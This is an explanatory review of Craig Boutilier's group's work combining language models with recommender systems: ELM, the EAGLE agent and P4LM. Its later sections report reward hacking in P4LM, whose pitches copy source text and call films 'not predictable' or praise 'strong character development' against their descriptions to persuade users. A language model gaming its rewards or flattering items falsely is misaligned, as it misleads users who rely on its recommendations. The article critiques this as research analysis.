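# Craig Boutilier's work on language models, embeddings and conversational recommendation

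## What the research is about and the ideas it uses

A recommender system is software that picks, from a large catalogue, the films, songs or products that a particular person is likely to want. Most such systems learn from behavior (what people watched, bought, clicked or rated) and store the result as lists of numbers, one for each person and one for each item. These numbers predict choices well, but people can't interpret them. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, writes fluently about films in general but has no record of what millions of customers chose or what a particular customer watched last week. Since 2023, Craig Boutilier, a Principal Scientist at Google, and a changing group of colleagues have studied how to combine language models with recommender systems.

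Someone who has rated two hundred films still cannot tell a conventional recommender that they want something lighter tonight, and the system does not explain why it suggested a film. Jeong, Chow and colleagues (2023) point out in *Factual and Personalized Recommendations using Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* that clicks and ratings leave little room for such requests or explanations. A conversational recommender could handle both in ordinary language, provided that its responses draw on the record of users' behavior. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2024), in *Recommender Ecosystems*, list combining behavior-based models with language models among the significant challenges that remain.

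The group's Embedding Language Model (ELM) describes embeddings, which are lists of numbers that people can't read, in words. Its EAGLE agent starts with a target embedding and steers a language model toward text that fits it. P4LM is designed to write recommendations that are both accurate and appealing. Other papers cover how to ask people what they want and how to test a recommender on simulated users.

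Boutilier came to this work from decision making under uncertainty, the study of how to choose well without fully knowing the outcomes or what people want. He took his doctorate at the University of Toronto in 1992, taught at the University of British Columbia, returned to Toronto in 1999 and chaired its computer science department from 2004 to 2010. According to Google Research's biography, *Craig Boutilier*, he then co-founded Granata Decision Systems with Tyler Lu and moved to Google in 2015. His recent papers draw on two of his older subjects, preference elicitation (learning what someone wants by asking them) and the Markov decision process (a mathematical model of choices made one after another).

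Guy Tennenholtz, who works on reinforcement learning and causal inference, is first author of the ELM and EAGLE papers, and Jihwan Jeong is first author of the P4LM paper. Yinlam Chow, whose background is in safe and risk-sensitive control according to Google Research's *Yinlam Chow*, is second author of all three. Chih-Wei Hsu, Martin Mladenov and Ofer Meshi are also recurring co-authors. In the dblp bibliography's publication list, *Craig Boutilier*, Boutilier's name usually comes last, where computer scientists customarily put a senior member of the team. *Recommender Ecosystems*, which lists him first, is an exception. Credit for any one result therefore belongs to everyone listed on the paper.

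### Embeddings and collaborative filtering

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an item or a person, arranged so that similar ones lie close together. Suppose a user has the embedding (0.8, 0.2), film A has (1, 0) and film B has (0, 1). To predict how much the user will like a film, the system takes the dot product of their embeddings, which means multiplying the user's numbers by the film's, position by position, and adding the results. This gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 for film A and 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for film B, so the system recommends film A. Real embeddings are longer but work in the same way.

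The numbers come from collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's ratings from the pattern of many people's ratings. Picture a table with a row for every film, a column for every user, and a rating wherever a user has rated a film. Nearly all of the table is blank. The system looks for embeddings whose dot products reproduce the ratings it has, and then uses the same dot products to fill in the blanks. In one common version, weighted alternating least squares, it minimizes

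Σ c(u,i) · (u·i − r(u,i))² + κ (‖u‖² + ‖i‖²)

Here u and i are the embeddings of a user and an item, r(u,i) is the rating, and c(u,i) is the weight given to that pair. The last term, scaled by κ, keeps the embedding values from growing large to fit noise. The method is called "alternating" because it solves for the users with the items fixed, then for the items with the users fixed, and repeats. A newer design, the two-tower model, replaces the direct solution with two neural networks, one for users and one for items, and still takes the dot product of their outputs.

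This procedure doesn't give any single number in a vector a meaning, such as "amount of comedy". Rotating the whole toy example by 45 degrees changes the user to roughly (0.42, 0.71), film A to (0.71, 0.71) and film B to (−0.71, 0.71). The dot products are still 0.8 and 0.2, so both versions fit the ratings equally well.

Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Embedding Spaces Using Large Language Models*, the ELM paper, use two kinds of embedding. A behavioral embedding comes only from what people rated or chose, so two films with unrelated plots can be close together because the same people enjoy both. A semantic embedding comes from text about the item. For each film, the team fed plot descriptions and reviews into a language model that turns text into vectors, then averaged the output. Semantic embeddings are easier to put back into words because they were made from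 text, but behavioral embeddings hold the knowledge that a language model lacks.

### Concept activation vectors

Before ELM, members of the group had already adapted a method from image recognition to read one quality at a time from a behavioral embedding. In 2018, Kim and colleagues had asked whether a network trained to recognize animals represented a concept such as stripes internally. The method uses a concept activation vector (CAV), which is a direction in an embedding space along which a quality increases. In *Discovering Personalized Semantics for Soft Attributes in Recommender Systems*, Göpfert, Haig and colleagues (2022) looked for such directions for what they call soft attributes, words like "funny", "violent" or "thought-provoking". There is no official list of the films these words describe, and people apply them differently.

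The researchers first train the recommender on ratings alone. They then collect films that users have tagged "funny" and, as counterexamples, films that the same users tagged with other words, and fit a direction that separates the two groups. The dot product of a film's embedding with that direction is its funniness score. If the direction in the toy example were (0.6, 0.8), film A would score 0.6 and film B 0.8, so B would be funnier even though this user is likely to prefer A. When someone asks for "something funnier", the system can shift that person's embedding along the direction and recommend again.

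There are two ways to do the fitting. The simpler one pools all users and treats every disagreement as an error. The other compares films only within one user's tags and requires, for example, that each film the user called funny score higher than each film the user gave only other tags. It allows for two people who agree on which of two films is more violent but differ on how violent a film must be to get the tag. On a MovieLens dataset of 20 million ratings (an older release of the film data described below), the pooled method reached an average accuracy of 0.727 over 164 common tags and the within-user method reached 0.803. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first is the share of labels that were correct and the second is the share of pairs that were correctly ordered.

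With the within-user method, the direction for "sci-fi" ordered 90.5% of pairs correctly and the one for "funny" 77.5%. As a control, Göpfert and colleagues invented a tag for films released in an odd-numbered year, which presumably has no bearing on anyone's taste. It scored 50.5%, close to chance. This supports their hypothesis that a recommender trained on ratings picks up a quality only when it helps to predict what people like.

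"Funny" scores lower partly because people mean different things by it, such as slapstick or dry satire. The team therefore sorted users into clusters, fitted a separate direction for each cluster, moved every user to the cluster whose direction best explained their tags, and repeated this until the clusters stopped changing. On an artificial "funny" tag, made by merging the tags for parody, satire and dark humor, this raised accuracy from 0.705 to 0.874. Some of that gain is probably overfitting, since the same procedure raised accuracy on the meaningless odd-year tag from 0.505 to 0.593, but most of it seems real.

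A straight direction cannot represent a taste for moderately violent films, because it implies that each user wants either as much violence as possible or as little as possible. Göpfert and colleagues eased this limit by also looking for directions in the network's hidden layers, which raised the within-user method's average to 0.820. The larger limit is that each direction needs its own tagged examples and yields only a single score per film, not a description. Tennenholtz and colleagues call such techniques useful but "fairly narrow in scope", which is the motivation for ELM.

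### Training a language model with rewards

Several of the group's systems depend on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and is adjusted to favor those that earn higher scores. This works for a language model because it writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The text so far is the situation, the next token is the action, and the model's rule for assigning probabilities to next tokens is the *policy*. A scoring function gives the completed text a number, the *reward*, and training makes the choices that led to high-scoring texts more probable. The score usually comes from a reward model, a second model trained to score text using examples that people or other language models have compared.

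Left alone, this process tends to go wrong. A reward model is only a stand-in for what its designers care about, and a policy trained hard against it can end up with odd text that happens to score well, a failure known as reward hacking. It can also lose some of the general skill that the language model had at the start. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting from the original model. Jeong and colleagues write the quantity to maximize, for a text Y, as the average of

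reward(Y) − β · log [ P_new(Y) / P_original(Y) ]

Suppose a reply earns a reward of 2.0, β is 0.5, and training has made the reply four times as probable as it was under the original model. The penalty is β times the natural logarithm of 4, or about 0.69, which leaves a net reward of about 1.31. A reply that is equally probable under both models has no penalty. Averaged over many replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, so the technique is called KL regularization. A larger β keeps the model closer to the original and gives the reward less influence. The penalty limits how much a flawed reward can change the model, but it doesn't correct the reward.

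Rewards can also be computed from embeddings. *Bridging Textual Profiles and Latent User Embeddings for Personalization* (2026) describes a language model that writes a profile of a user from their history and receives two rewards. One depends on whether the profile's text is enough to predict the next item the user chooses. The other depends on how closely an embedding of the profile matches the embeddings of the items the user went on to choose. The problem Boutilier's group took up in 2023 is therefore still being studied.

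### The film data

Most of the early experiments use MovieLens 25M, a public dataset from GroupLens, a research group at the University of Minnesota that runs a film recommendation site. GroupLens' *ml 25m README* (2019) reports 25,000,095 ratings of 62,423 films by 162,541 users, made between January 1995 and November 2019 on a scale from half a star to five stars. Only about one in four hundred of the possible pairs of user and film has a rating.

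Two features of the data affect what the experiments can show. GroupLens included only people who had rated at least 20 films, so the data leave out newcomers about whom a recommender has almost no information. The files also contain titles, genres and short tags, but no plots, reviews or descriptions of what a user likes. The ELM and P4LM teams had to generate that text by prompting PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, so their systems learned much of their writing about films from PaLM 2's output. GroupLens has since published a larger set, with 32 million ratings up to October 2023.

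### Users and creators

All of this assumes that a good recommendation has a high dot product for the person who receives it. In *Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier and colleagues argue that this is too narrow, because a recommender also affects the people who make the items, and their decisions determine what can be recommended later. They want designers to judge a system by the long-run welfare of users and creators together, and to borrow tools from mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to set rules for people who each pursue their own interest.

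The paper's example has two creators and eight users. Five users are closer in taste to the first creator and three to the second, and a creator who draws fewer than four users leaves. If the system sends everyone to their best match, the second creator leaves, and three users get content they like less. If it instead sends the second creator one more user, who is nearly indifferent between the two, both creators stay and total user welfare is higher. That user and the first creator each lose a little. Whether this is fair depends on how the designer weighs one person's benefit against another's, and the paper offers no universal rule for that.

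The example assumes that the system knows perfectly what people like. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, 2023), a longer version of the argument, stresses that a real system has only estimates and must actively improve them, for example by asking users. It also observes that a platform's embeddings amount to market research, since they can reveal a spot where a film would please many users but none exists yet. Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding-Aligned Language Models*, call such a spot a content gap if filling it would benefit both users and creators. A creator cannot use a list of coordinates, so someone has to turn the spot into a description of a film.

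## Describing an embedding in words and writing toward a target

Unlike a concept activation vector, the group's Embedding Language Model (ELM) takes open-ended requests. Users can ask it to summarize a film, say who would enjoy it, or describe a film halfway between two others. The last request is the hard one because no such film exists, so an ordinary chatbot has no title to work from.

### How ELM works

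A language model first converts each token into a vector, and all its later layers work on vectors. Tennenholtz and colleagues take advantage of this by adding an adapter, a small two-layer neural network that converts a film's embedding into a vector of the same kind as a token's. That vector goes into the prompt where the film's title would have been, and the rest of the model processes it like a token's vector, even though it doesn't correspond to an actual word.

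The team trains only the adapter for the first 20,000 steps, then trains it together with the language model for another 300,000. A new adapter produces vectors that are meaningless to the language model, and training both from the start can get stuck. In a tiny test, the model had to answer "one" to the embedding (1, 0) and "two" to (0, 1). When the team trained everything from the start, the model still gave the same word for both inputs after 100,000 steps. When the team trained the adapter first, the model learned the task in fewer than 1,000 steps.

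Training ELM also required examples of good answers. The team built ELM on PaLM 2-XS, a small version of PaLM 2, and had the larger PaLM 2-L write the answers. PaLM 2-L received a film's title and a request, such as "write a long positive review", with an instruction not to name the film. ELM received the same request with the film's semantic embedding as its only information about the film, and learned to reproduce PaLM 2-L's answer.

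There are 24 film tasks of this kind, including writing summaries and reviews, pitching a film to a producer, making a plot scarier, and comparing two films. A separate model handles a 25th task, writing a user profile. PaLM 2-L described each user in ten bullet points, based on five films the user had rated highly and five they had rated poorly. ELM had to write that profile from the user's behavioral embedding alone.

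ELM therefore also learns PaLM 2-L's mistakes. When the team repeated the work on Amazon clothing reviews, PaLM 2-L listed a buyer's shoe size in one training profile, although the profile was based on a single review of a hat.

### Checking text against a vector

Tennenholtz and colleagues introduced two measures that compare a film's description with its embedding, because a film that doesn't exist has no original description to compare against.

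*Semantic consistency* means turning ELM's text back into an embedding and measuring how close it lands to the one ELM started from. Take film A at (1, 0) and film B at (0, 1), so that the midpoint is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose ELM's description of the midpoint re-embeds at (0.6, 0.4). The measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (0.707 × 0.721) ≈ 0.98

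A score of 1 would mean that the two vectors point in exactly the same direction.

*Behavioral consistency* measures whether the text can predict ratings. For a user profile, a text-based ranking program orders a set of films by how well they match the profile, and the team compares that order with the user's real ratings. A film the user never rated counts as zero stars. Since ratings are sparse, most films in a random set will count as zero, and the score may depend as much on guessing which films a person has seen as on which ones they liked.

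Both measures share a weakness, because the encoder that produced the semantic embeddings also re-embeds ELM's text and does the ranking. If the encoder doesn't detect some kind of error, such as a plot that makes no sense, the scores won't reflect it.

### ELM's results

For films held out of training, the team asked 100 people to rate ELM's answers, and rescaled their ratings to run from 0 to 1. These are six of the 24 tasks:

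| Task | Semantic consistency | Raters: fits the plot | Raters: language | Raters: does the task well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch to a producer | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Positive review | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Neutral review | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Sadder version | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Similarities and differences of two films | 0.86 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| What two neighboring films share | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

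ELM does well on most single-film tasks. The last two rows show that semantic consistency is a poor guide to quality, since raters thought poorly of the comparisons that scored 0.86 and liked the ones that scored 0.77. The paper gives no score for text about an unrelated film, so it is hard to tell how far above chance 0.9 is.

On the Amazon data, raters judged whether positive reviews were plausible for the product, and gave ELM's reviews 0.91 and real ones 0.85. One rating form is for a women's Timex watch, but both descriptions on it, apparently one from Amazon's data and one from ELM, are of a men's wallet. ELM repeated the cataloguing error because it describes whatever went into the vector.

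To test points where no film exists, the team averaged the embeddings of various films with that of *Forrest Gump*. For the midpoint with *I, Robot*, ELM wrote about a naive man in a small town who repairs a robot from a crashed spaceship and goes on the run with it. The team then asked two 2023 models, PaLM 2-L and GPT-4, to write about the same midpoints, giving them the films' titles, one worked example and a request to interpolate "in the same embedding space". Their text was significantly further from the target than ELM's, as one would expect, since neither model had access to the space. The result shows that two titles aren't enough to identify a point in a particular company's embeddings, but it doesn't show which model invents the better film.

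ELM's consistency drops as the target moves away from real films, whether between two of them or outward along a direction such as "funny". With user profiles, however, behavioral consistency rose as the team pushed a user's embedding further in one direction. Tennenholtz and colleagues suspect that this turns the user into a caricature who wants almost nothing but comedies and is therefore easy to predict. In one example, they pushed a user who disliked comedies toward "funny". The new profile included a liking for humor, but it lost the user's taste for foreign films and turned a fondness for "dark and suspenseful" films into a dislike of dark ones. Some of that may be random variation in the writing, but adjusting a profile along these directions will probably change other tastes too.

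### Later work on reading embeddings

The first ELM was trained on Google's own models, and its code was not public. In *ctELM*, Ondov, Chang and colleagues (2026) at Yale built an open version on Llama 3.1, a freely available model with 8 billion parameters. They trained it on about 190,000 summaries of clinical trials. It reconstructed summaries from their embeddings with a semantic consistency of up to 0.87. The best version of Vec2Text, an established method for recovering text from embeddings, reached 0.82, though it used a smaller language model.

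The Yale group then averaged the embeddings of random pairs of trials, had ctELM write a trial summary from each average, and showed each one to a medically trained reader beside a real summary. The readers mistook the generated trial for the real one in 44% of 50 pairs, where guessing would give about 50%. Both readers had co-written the paper, so the test would be worth repeating with outside readers. Moving an embedding along a direction for sex or age also changed the patients in the generated trial as intended.

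ctELM did not need every part of the original training method. It worked with one to five training tasks and without the separate adapter stage, which the Google team had called essential. Training the adapter first still helped on the smaller training set (0.86 against 0.83), but it made almost no difference with 1.2 million examples. One likely reason the stage could be skipped is that Ondov and colleagues adjusted the language model through a small set of added parameters, so early training could do less damage to it. They regard each ELM as specific to the texts and tasks it was trained on, and warn that a trial that reads plausibly may be medically or ethically unsound.

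ctELM's embeddings came from text, so it confirms the easier half of the idea. Behavioral embeddings are harder, and for these there is now a rival approach. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, a paper from Amazon, treat a user's embedding as a weighted sum of a few habits, for example 0.7 of "dog lover" and 0.3 of "new parent". A sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each embedding from a small number of learned directions, finds the habits. A language model then names each one after comparing users who have it with users who don't. On invented shoppers with 75 known habits, the method recovered the habits better than older techniques did. It needs no written profile for each user, which ELM's training does, and it gives a weight for every habit. What it produces is a list of labels, though, and a list can't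 answer a follow-up question.

Other groups have varied the adapter. ELM maps an embedding to a single token position, and its paper leaves longer versions to future work. *SemCSE-Multi* (2025), which decodes embeddings of scientific papers, uses five positions for each embedding. *Do LLMs Benefit from User and Item Embeddings in Recommendation Tasks?* (2026) puts behavioral embeddings of a user and of the items in their history into a prompt to predict the next item. P4LM, the group's own model for writing recommendations, uses adapters like ELM's.

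### Content gaps and the EAGLE agent

A year after ELM, the group tried the reverse approach with EAGLE (Embedding-Aligned Guided Language agent). EAGLE starts with a description of a real film and changes it step by step until the description's embedding scores well, without ever decoding a vector.

The intended use is finding content gaps. To judge whether a point z is one, Tennenholtz and colleagues define its value as

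U(z) = users' utility + creators' utility + distance from existing content

The experiment uses a narrower formula:

U(z) = u·z + λ · (sum of the distances from z to the three nearest existing films)

Here u is the embedding of one user and λ sets how much novelty counts. For the user at (0.8, 0.2), a new film at (0.9, 0.3) has a predicted appeal of 0.78. If its three nearest neighbors are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 away and λ is 0.1, novelty adds 0.1 and the total is 0.88. The formula no longer includes creators or other users. The team tested whether a system can rework an existing film to suit a particular person, a much narrower task than finding a gap in a market.

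One round of EAGLE goes like this:

1. The system takes a film's description, which consists of a plot, reasons to like it and reasons to dislike it, together with a written profile of the user.
2. The agent, a small language model, proposes one edit, such as adding a mentor figure.
3. A large language model, which training leaves unchanged, rewrites the description accordingly.
4. After five edits, an encoder converts the final description into a behavioral embedding, and the formula gives its utility.

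That final utility is the agent's only reward in reinforcement learning, apart from the usual KL penalty. The agent and the encoder are both versions of Gemini Nano-2, which has 3.25 billion parameters. Gemini Pro did the rewriting during most of the training, and Gemini Ultra did it during most of the tests. All three models are from the first Gemini generation, from December 2023.

In one of the paper's examples, EAGLE adapts *Black Hawk Down* for a user who likes fast, popular entertainment. The agent chooses five edits in turn: a shorter running time, a bigger part for the Somali interpreter, more action, a mentor, and a shorter running time again. The resulting description is of an invented raid in 2023 with a Somali informant named Amina. Its plot summary includes the sentence "The runtime is streamlined, focusing on the essential action and suspense." The rewriting model put the edit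 itself into the summary, although running time is not part of a plot. The encoder takes the description as input, and a reward based on descriptions does not discourage such additions.

### Choosing which edits to practice on

Before reinforcement learning, the agent learned to make sensible edits by imitating examples. Gemini Ultra wrote 100 candidate edits for each film, 50 general and 50 aimed at a particular user. The team compared training on all 100, on only those with the best immediate result, and on ten chosen by *G-optimal design*, a statistical method for picking experiments that cover all directions well.

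Suppose a film has three possible edits, and the embeddings of the rewritten films are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Two of the edits do the same thing. If the agent tries all three equally often, it explores the first direction twice as much as the second. G-optimal design measures this imbalance. With q(a) as the probability of trying edit a and z(a) as the embedding it leads to, it computes

Σ = sum of q(a) · z(a) z(a)ᵀ, and then the largest value of z(a)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ z(a)

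The largest value belongs to the edit whose direction the agent explores least. With equal probabilities, Σ has 2/3 and 1/3 on its diagonal, so the three edits have values of 1.5, 1.5 and 3. With probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, both diagonal entries are 1/2 and every edit has a value of 2. In two dimensions, no choice of probabilities can bring the largest value below 2. Finding the exact optimum is generally impractical for large sets, so the team drew random groups of ten edits until one met its criterion. For most films, this took at most ten draws.

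### EAGLE against ELM

For the comparison, Tennenholtz and colleagues trained an ELM to describe films from behavioral embeddings, searched near an existing film for the point with the highest utility, and had the ELM describe it. A pool of 124 raters then saw the original film and the new one in random order. The middle columns show the share of raters who preferred the new film, first on behalf of a MovieLens user whose profile they had read and then for themselves. The last column shows a score for how different the two films seemed.

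| Method | Computed utility | Preferred for the user | Preferred for themselves | Difference from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELM | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Imitation only, all edits | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| EAGLE, all edits | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| EAGLE, best immediate edits | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| EAGLE, G-optimal edits | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

EAGLE clearly outperforms ELM, and most raters preferred the original film to ELM's suggestion. The search partly explains this result. Both terms of the utility formula keep growing as a point moves away from the existing films in the user's direction. For example, a "film" at (9, 3) would have a predicted appeal of 7.8, ten times that of the film at (0.9, 0.3). Real films occupy only some regions of the space, and nobody knows exactly where those regions end. A search for high utility tends to move toward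 the edges, where a vector may correspond to no possible film and ELM has seen nothing similar in training. EAGLE avoids this problem because it always starts from text, and any text has an embedding.

The comparison was also unfair to ELM. ELM's own film tests used semantic embeddings, but here it had to recover a plot from rating patterns, which may not contain one. ELM also had to write the whole description itself, whereas Gemini Ultra did the writing for EAGLE. This difference seems to matter, because the agent in the table's second row, which had only imitated sample edits, had a lower computed utility than ELM, yet raters preferred its films almost twice as often. EAGLE's agent also reads the same kind of profile that the raters used to judge the result.

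EAGLE depends heavily on which edits it can choose from. Without the personalized edits, utility fell from 0.75 to 0.56, and the preference score from raters judging on the user's behalf fell from 0.76 to 0.54. Letting the agent make five changes in one step, as well as the usual single changes, raised the preference score to 0.88 with almost no change in utility. Films that already had high ratings got about 5% worse on average, while poorly rated ones improved by about 30%. The team attributes this to the five-star scale, on which a favorite can't be rated any higher, and suggests keeping a new version only if it scores higher than the original.

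When GPT-4 replaced Gemini Ultra as the rewriting model, with no further training, the computed utility that EAGLE is trained to raise fell from 0.75 to 0.65, but the raters' preference on the user's behalf rose from 0.76 to 0.86. The encoder was trained on descriptions written by Gemini Ultra, so it may be less accurate on GPT-4's style.

An additional test on Amazon clothing used Gemini in place of human raters. User preference rose from 0.33 to 0.64, but some of the rewritten products are absurd. For a parent who buys clothes for a daughter, EAGLE rewrote the description of a men's undershirt designed to hide a gun. The new description left out the gun and advertised sizes and colors "to perfectly match your child's wardrobe", but it was still for a men's undershirt.

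ELM is the natural choice for describing an existing embedding, such as a user's, because it accepts any vector and answers in one pass. It needs retraining whenever the embeddings or the desired outputs change, and its descriptions become less reliable for embeddings far from real data. The evidence favors EAGLE for proposing something new. It can use whatever large model is available to do the writing, and its list of edits shows how it arrived at the result. Training takes five to seven days on the equivalent of 16 A100 processors, with constant calls to the large model, and there is no guarantee that any sequence of edits leads to the best point in the embedding space. Tennenholtz and colleagues think a combination of the two might work best, but they did not build one.

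## Writing recommendations that are accurate and personal

ELM and EAGLE describe films, real or invented. A conversational recommender also has to tell a particular person why a film might suit them, without making things up. *Factual and Informative Review Generation for Explainable Recommendation* found that earlier models built to justify recommendations with review-like text often stated false facts. These models were already known to tend toward praise that would fit almost any product. P4LM, which grew out of Jeong's internship under Yinlam Chow at Google Research, is the group's attempt to fix these problems.

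Jeong and colleagues want the text to present an item's real merits and drawbacks as they relate to one person's tastes. They write that the model is not meant to "convince" users in the traditional sense. A conventional recommender picks the film, and P4LM only writes the text recommending it. P4LM receives a written description of the film but no written profile of the user. It also receives behavioral embeddings of the film and the user, which pass through adapters like ELM's.

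The team first trained P4LM to imitate sample pitches generated by PaLM 2-L. They expected imitation alone to fall short because a model can predict most of a pitch's words from the film's description, so it may learn to ignore the embeddings. Reinforcement learning with four rewards is meant to prevent that.

### The four rewards

*Precision* measures whether the pitch is faithful to the film's description. A classifier estimates the probability that the description entails the pitch, meaning that if the description is true, the pitch must be too. Jeong and colleagues note that a model can score well by copying the description or writing almost nothing of substance, which is one reason for the other three rewards.

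*Appeal* comes from comparisons. A language model wrote pitches for films, and a language model then judged which of two pitches was more convincing. The team trained a reward model to give each text a score, App, that accounts for these judgments under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for pairwise contests:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(App(A)) / [ exp(App(A)) + exp(App(B)) ]

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the probability is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 0.73. The paper's formula has the losing text's score in the numerator, which would give 0.27, but the accompanying training objective is correct.

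*Personalization* uses the same formula with different comparisons. A language model rewrote an existing pitch for a user based on the user's profile, and the team counted the rewritten version as the more personal of the two. A language model also compared tailored pitches with one another. The resulting reward model scores a text given the embeddings of the film and the user.

*Preference relevance* measures whether the pitch covers the tastes that matter for this film. An encoder turns the film's description, the pitch and each sentence of the user's profile into vectors. The system picks the profile sentences closest to the description, then averages their cosine similarity to the pitch. A fourth model learns to predict that average.

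When P4LM finishes a pitch, it receives

R = 2.0 · precision + 0.1 · appeal + 1.0 · personalization + 1.0 · preference relevance

minus the usual KL penalty. The team chose the weights by trying out combinations.

### Results on the automatic scores

The team tested the models on 200 user-film pairs held out of training. PaLM 2-L, a much larger model, received the film's description, the user's written profile and instructions to be factual, persuasive and personal. Two other models had been trained only to imitate the sample pitches, one from written profiles and the other from embeddings.

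| Model | Precision | Personalization | Appeal | Preference relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L | 0.57 | −8.70 | −1.84 | 93.22 |
| Imitation, from text | 0.53 | −7.45 | −0.82 | 93.09 |
| Imitation, from embeddings | 0.54 | −12.28 | −0.83 | 93.14 |
| P4LM | 0.71 | −5.94 | 3.45 | 90.94 |
| P4LM-S (smaller) | 0.65 | −5.72 | 4.74 | 90.04 |

P4LM scores higher than PaLM 2-L on three of the four measures and slightly lower on preference relevance. Jeong and colleagues accept the lower score because they consider personalization the most important quality of a recommendation and accuracy the most critical property of the text. A negative score does not in itself indicate failure, because Bradley–Terry scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

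These scores come from the same reward models that trained P4LM, so the table mainly shows that training succeeded in optimizing for those rewards. It can't show that people would find the pitches more accurate or personal.

The weights alone also don't show how much each score contributes to the total reward. Precision has the largest weight, but it can only range from 0 to 1. If training used the scales in the table, P4LM's gain in precision over PaLM 2-L added 0.28 to its total reward, and its gain in personalization added 2.76, about ten times as much.

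A pitch with high precision can also be false, because PaLM 2-L wrote the descriptions and some are wrong. In its description of *Terminator 2*, humans send a soldier back in time to protect John Connor, but in the film the protector is a reprogrammed Terminator. P4LM's pitch repeats the error and names the soldier as Kyle Reese, who is from the first film. The model that had only imitated pitches got the protector right from its own knowledge, but Jeong and colleagues count such additions against it because they are not in the description.

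### What human raters found

The team hired 100 people to rate pitches from 1 to 5 on accuracy, personalization and appeal. The 2023 paper reports their ratings only for four experimental models, each trained on a single reward, and not for the full P4LM or PaLM 2-L. The table shows the raters' averages alongside the automatic scores.

| Trained only for | Precision: automatic | Precision: human | Personalization: automatic | Personalization: human | Appeal: automatic | Appeal: human |
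|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.76 | 4.18 | −11.23 | 3.92 | −0.64 | 4.36 |
| Personalization | 0.47 | 4.33 | −0.77 | 3.96 | 8.62 | 4.05 |
| Appeal | 0.52 | 4.53 | −6.40 | 3.94 | 6.05 | 4.43 |
| Preference relevance | 0.50 | 4.44 | −10.61 | 3.93 | 0.72 | 4.39 |

The model trained only for precision has the highest automatic precision score but the lowest human rating for precision. The automatic personalization scores are even less credible. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between −0.77 and −11.23 means odds of about 35,000 to 1 that the first pitch is more personal, but human raters put the two models only 0.04 points apart, within the margin of error. The model trained for personalization also has the highest automatic score for appeal but the lowest human rating for appeal.

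Jeong and colleagues suggest that this is reward hacking, which fits the precision column fairly well. The automatic and human scores rank the three models that did not train on precision in the same order, and only the model that did train on it breaks the pattern. But three models with nearly equal automatic scores are weak evidence, and the raters may also have contributed to the mismatch. Raters had to check a long pitch against a long plot, and they gave the highest marks for accuracy to the model they also found most appealing, so fluent writing may have seemed more accurate to them. The sample form would also confuse anyone who knows the films, because its plot of *The Empire Strikes Back* continues into the ending of *Return of the Jedi*.

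Preference relevance has a different weakness because its scores vary little between models. Training for it alone produced a score of 92.46, no better than the 93.14 that the embedding-based model reached by imitation. All nine models in the study averaged between about 90 and 93, even those trained only on other rewards, so pitches may be able to score well without reflecting a particular user's tastes. That makes it hard to accept the team's view that the imitation model's 93.14 shows it had learned to read users' embeddings, especially since it has the worst personalization score of the nine.

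The team proposes to counter reward hacking by combining several rewards, so that each one limits how far the model can exploit the others. The idea is reasonable, and the full P4LM keeps a precision of 0.71 while improving on two other measures. But these are also automatic scores, the kind of measure that is in doubt. A proper test would have people rate the full model beside the single-reward models, and the 2023 paper doesn't include one.

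The sample pitches suggest that some reward hacking remained. P4LM's pitch for *X-Men Origins: Wolverine* copies much of the film's description almost word for word, including the ending. Jeong and colleagues had warned about this shortcut, among others, and they attribute it to the precision reward. Copying keeps a pitch consistent with its source, but few people want a recommendation that spoils the film.

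### Persuasion against accuracy

The *Wolverine* pitch has a worse problem, because it contradicts the film's description. The description mentions that critics found the story clichéd, but P4LM's pitch, written for a user who dislikes predictable films and weak plots, calls the film "not predictable or formulaic". The imitation model's pitch, by contrast, calls the story "a bit clichéd". Jeong and colleagues still count P4LM's line in its favor, because it addresses one of the user's preferences.

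The same thing happens with *Frozen*. The description mentions complaints about underdeveloped characters, but P4LM's pitch says the film has "strong character development". The imitation model makes a similar mistake, but P4LM's pitch still received the higher precision score. The classifier gives one score to the whole text, so a long stretch of copied plot may outweigh a false sentence. Three examples can't show how common this is. But the team chose them because P4LM scored much higher than the imitation model on at least one measure, so they do show what the rewards can favor.

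The training data help to explain it. The prompts behind the appeal reward tell a language model to "convince someone to watch this movie" and ask which pitch would better persuade the user. The prompts behind the personalization reward ask for a rewrite that is "more convincing to the user based on their preferences". Two of the four rewards therefore measure persuasion, at least in part. This overlap offers a simpler explanation for why training on personalization raised appeal than the one Jeong and colleagues suggest, which is that tailored text may be inherently appealing. No reward is specifically for mentioning drawbacks, even though they are part of the stated aim. The precision reward can penalize a false claim, but a pitch can leave out every fault and still be fully consistent with the description.

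A dull description can put someone off a recommended film they would love, so Jeong and colleagues argue that appealing text has value as long as it doesn't sacrifice accuracy or the user's welfare. *Factual and Personalized Recommendation Language Modeling with Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2024) explicitly lists making users more likely to accept recommendations among its aims.

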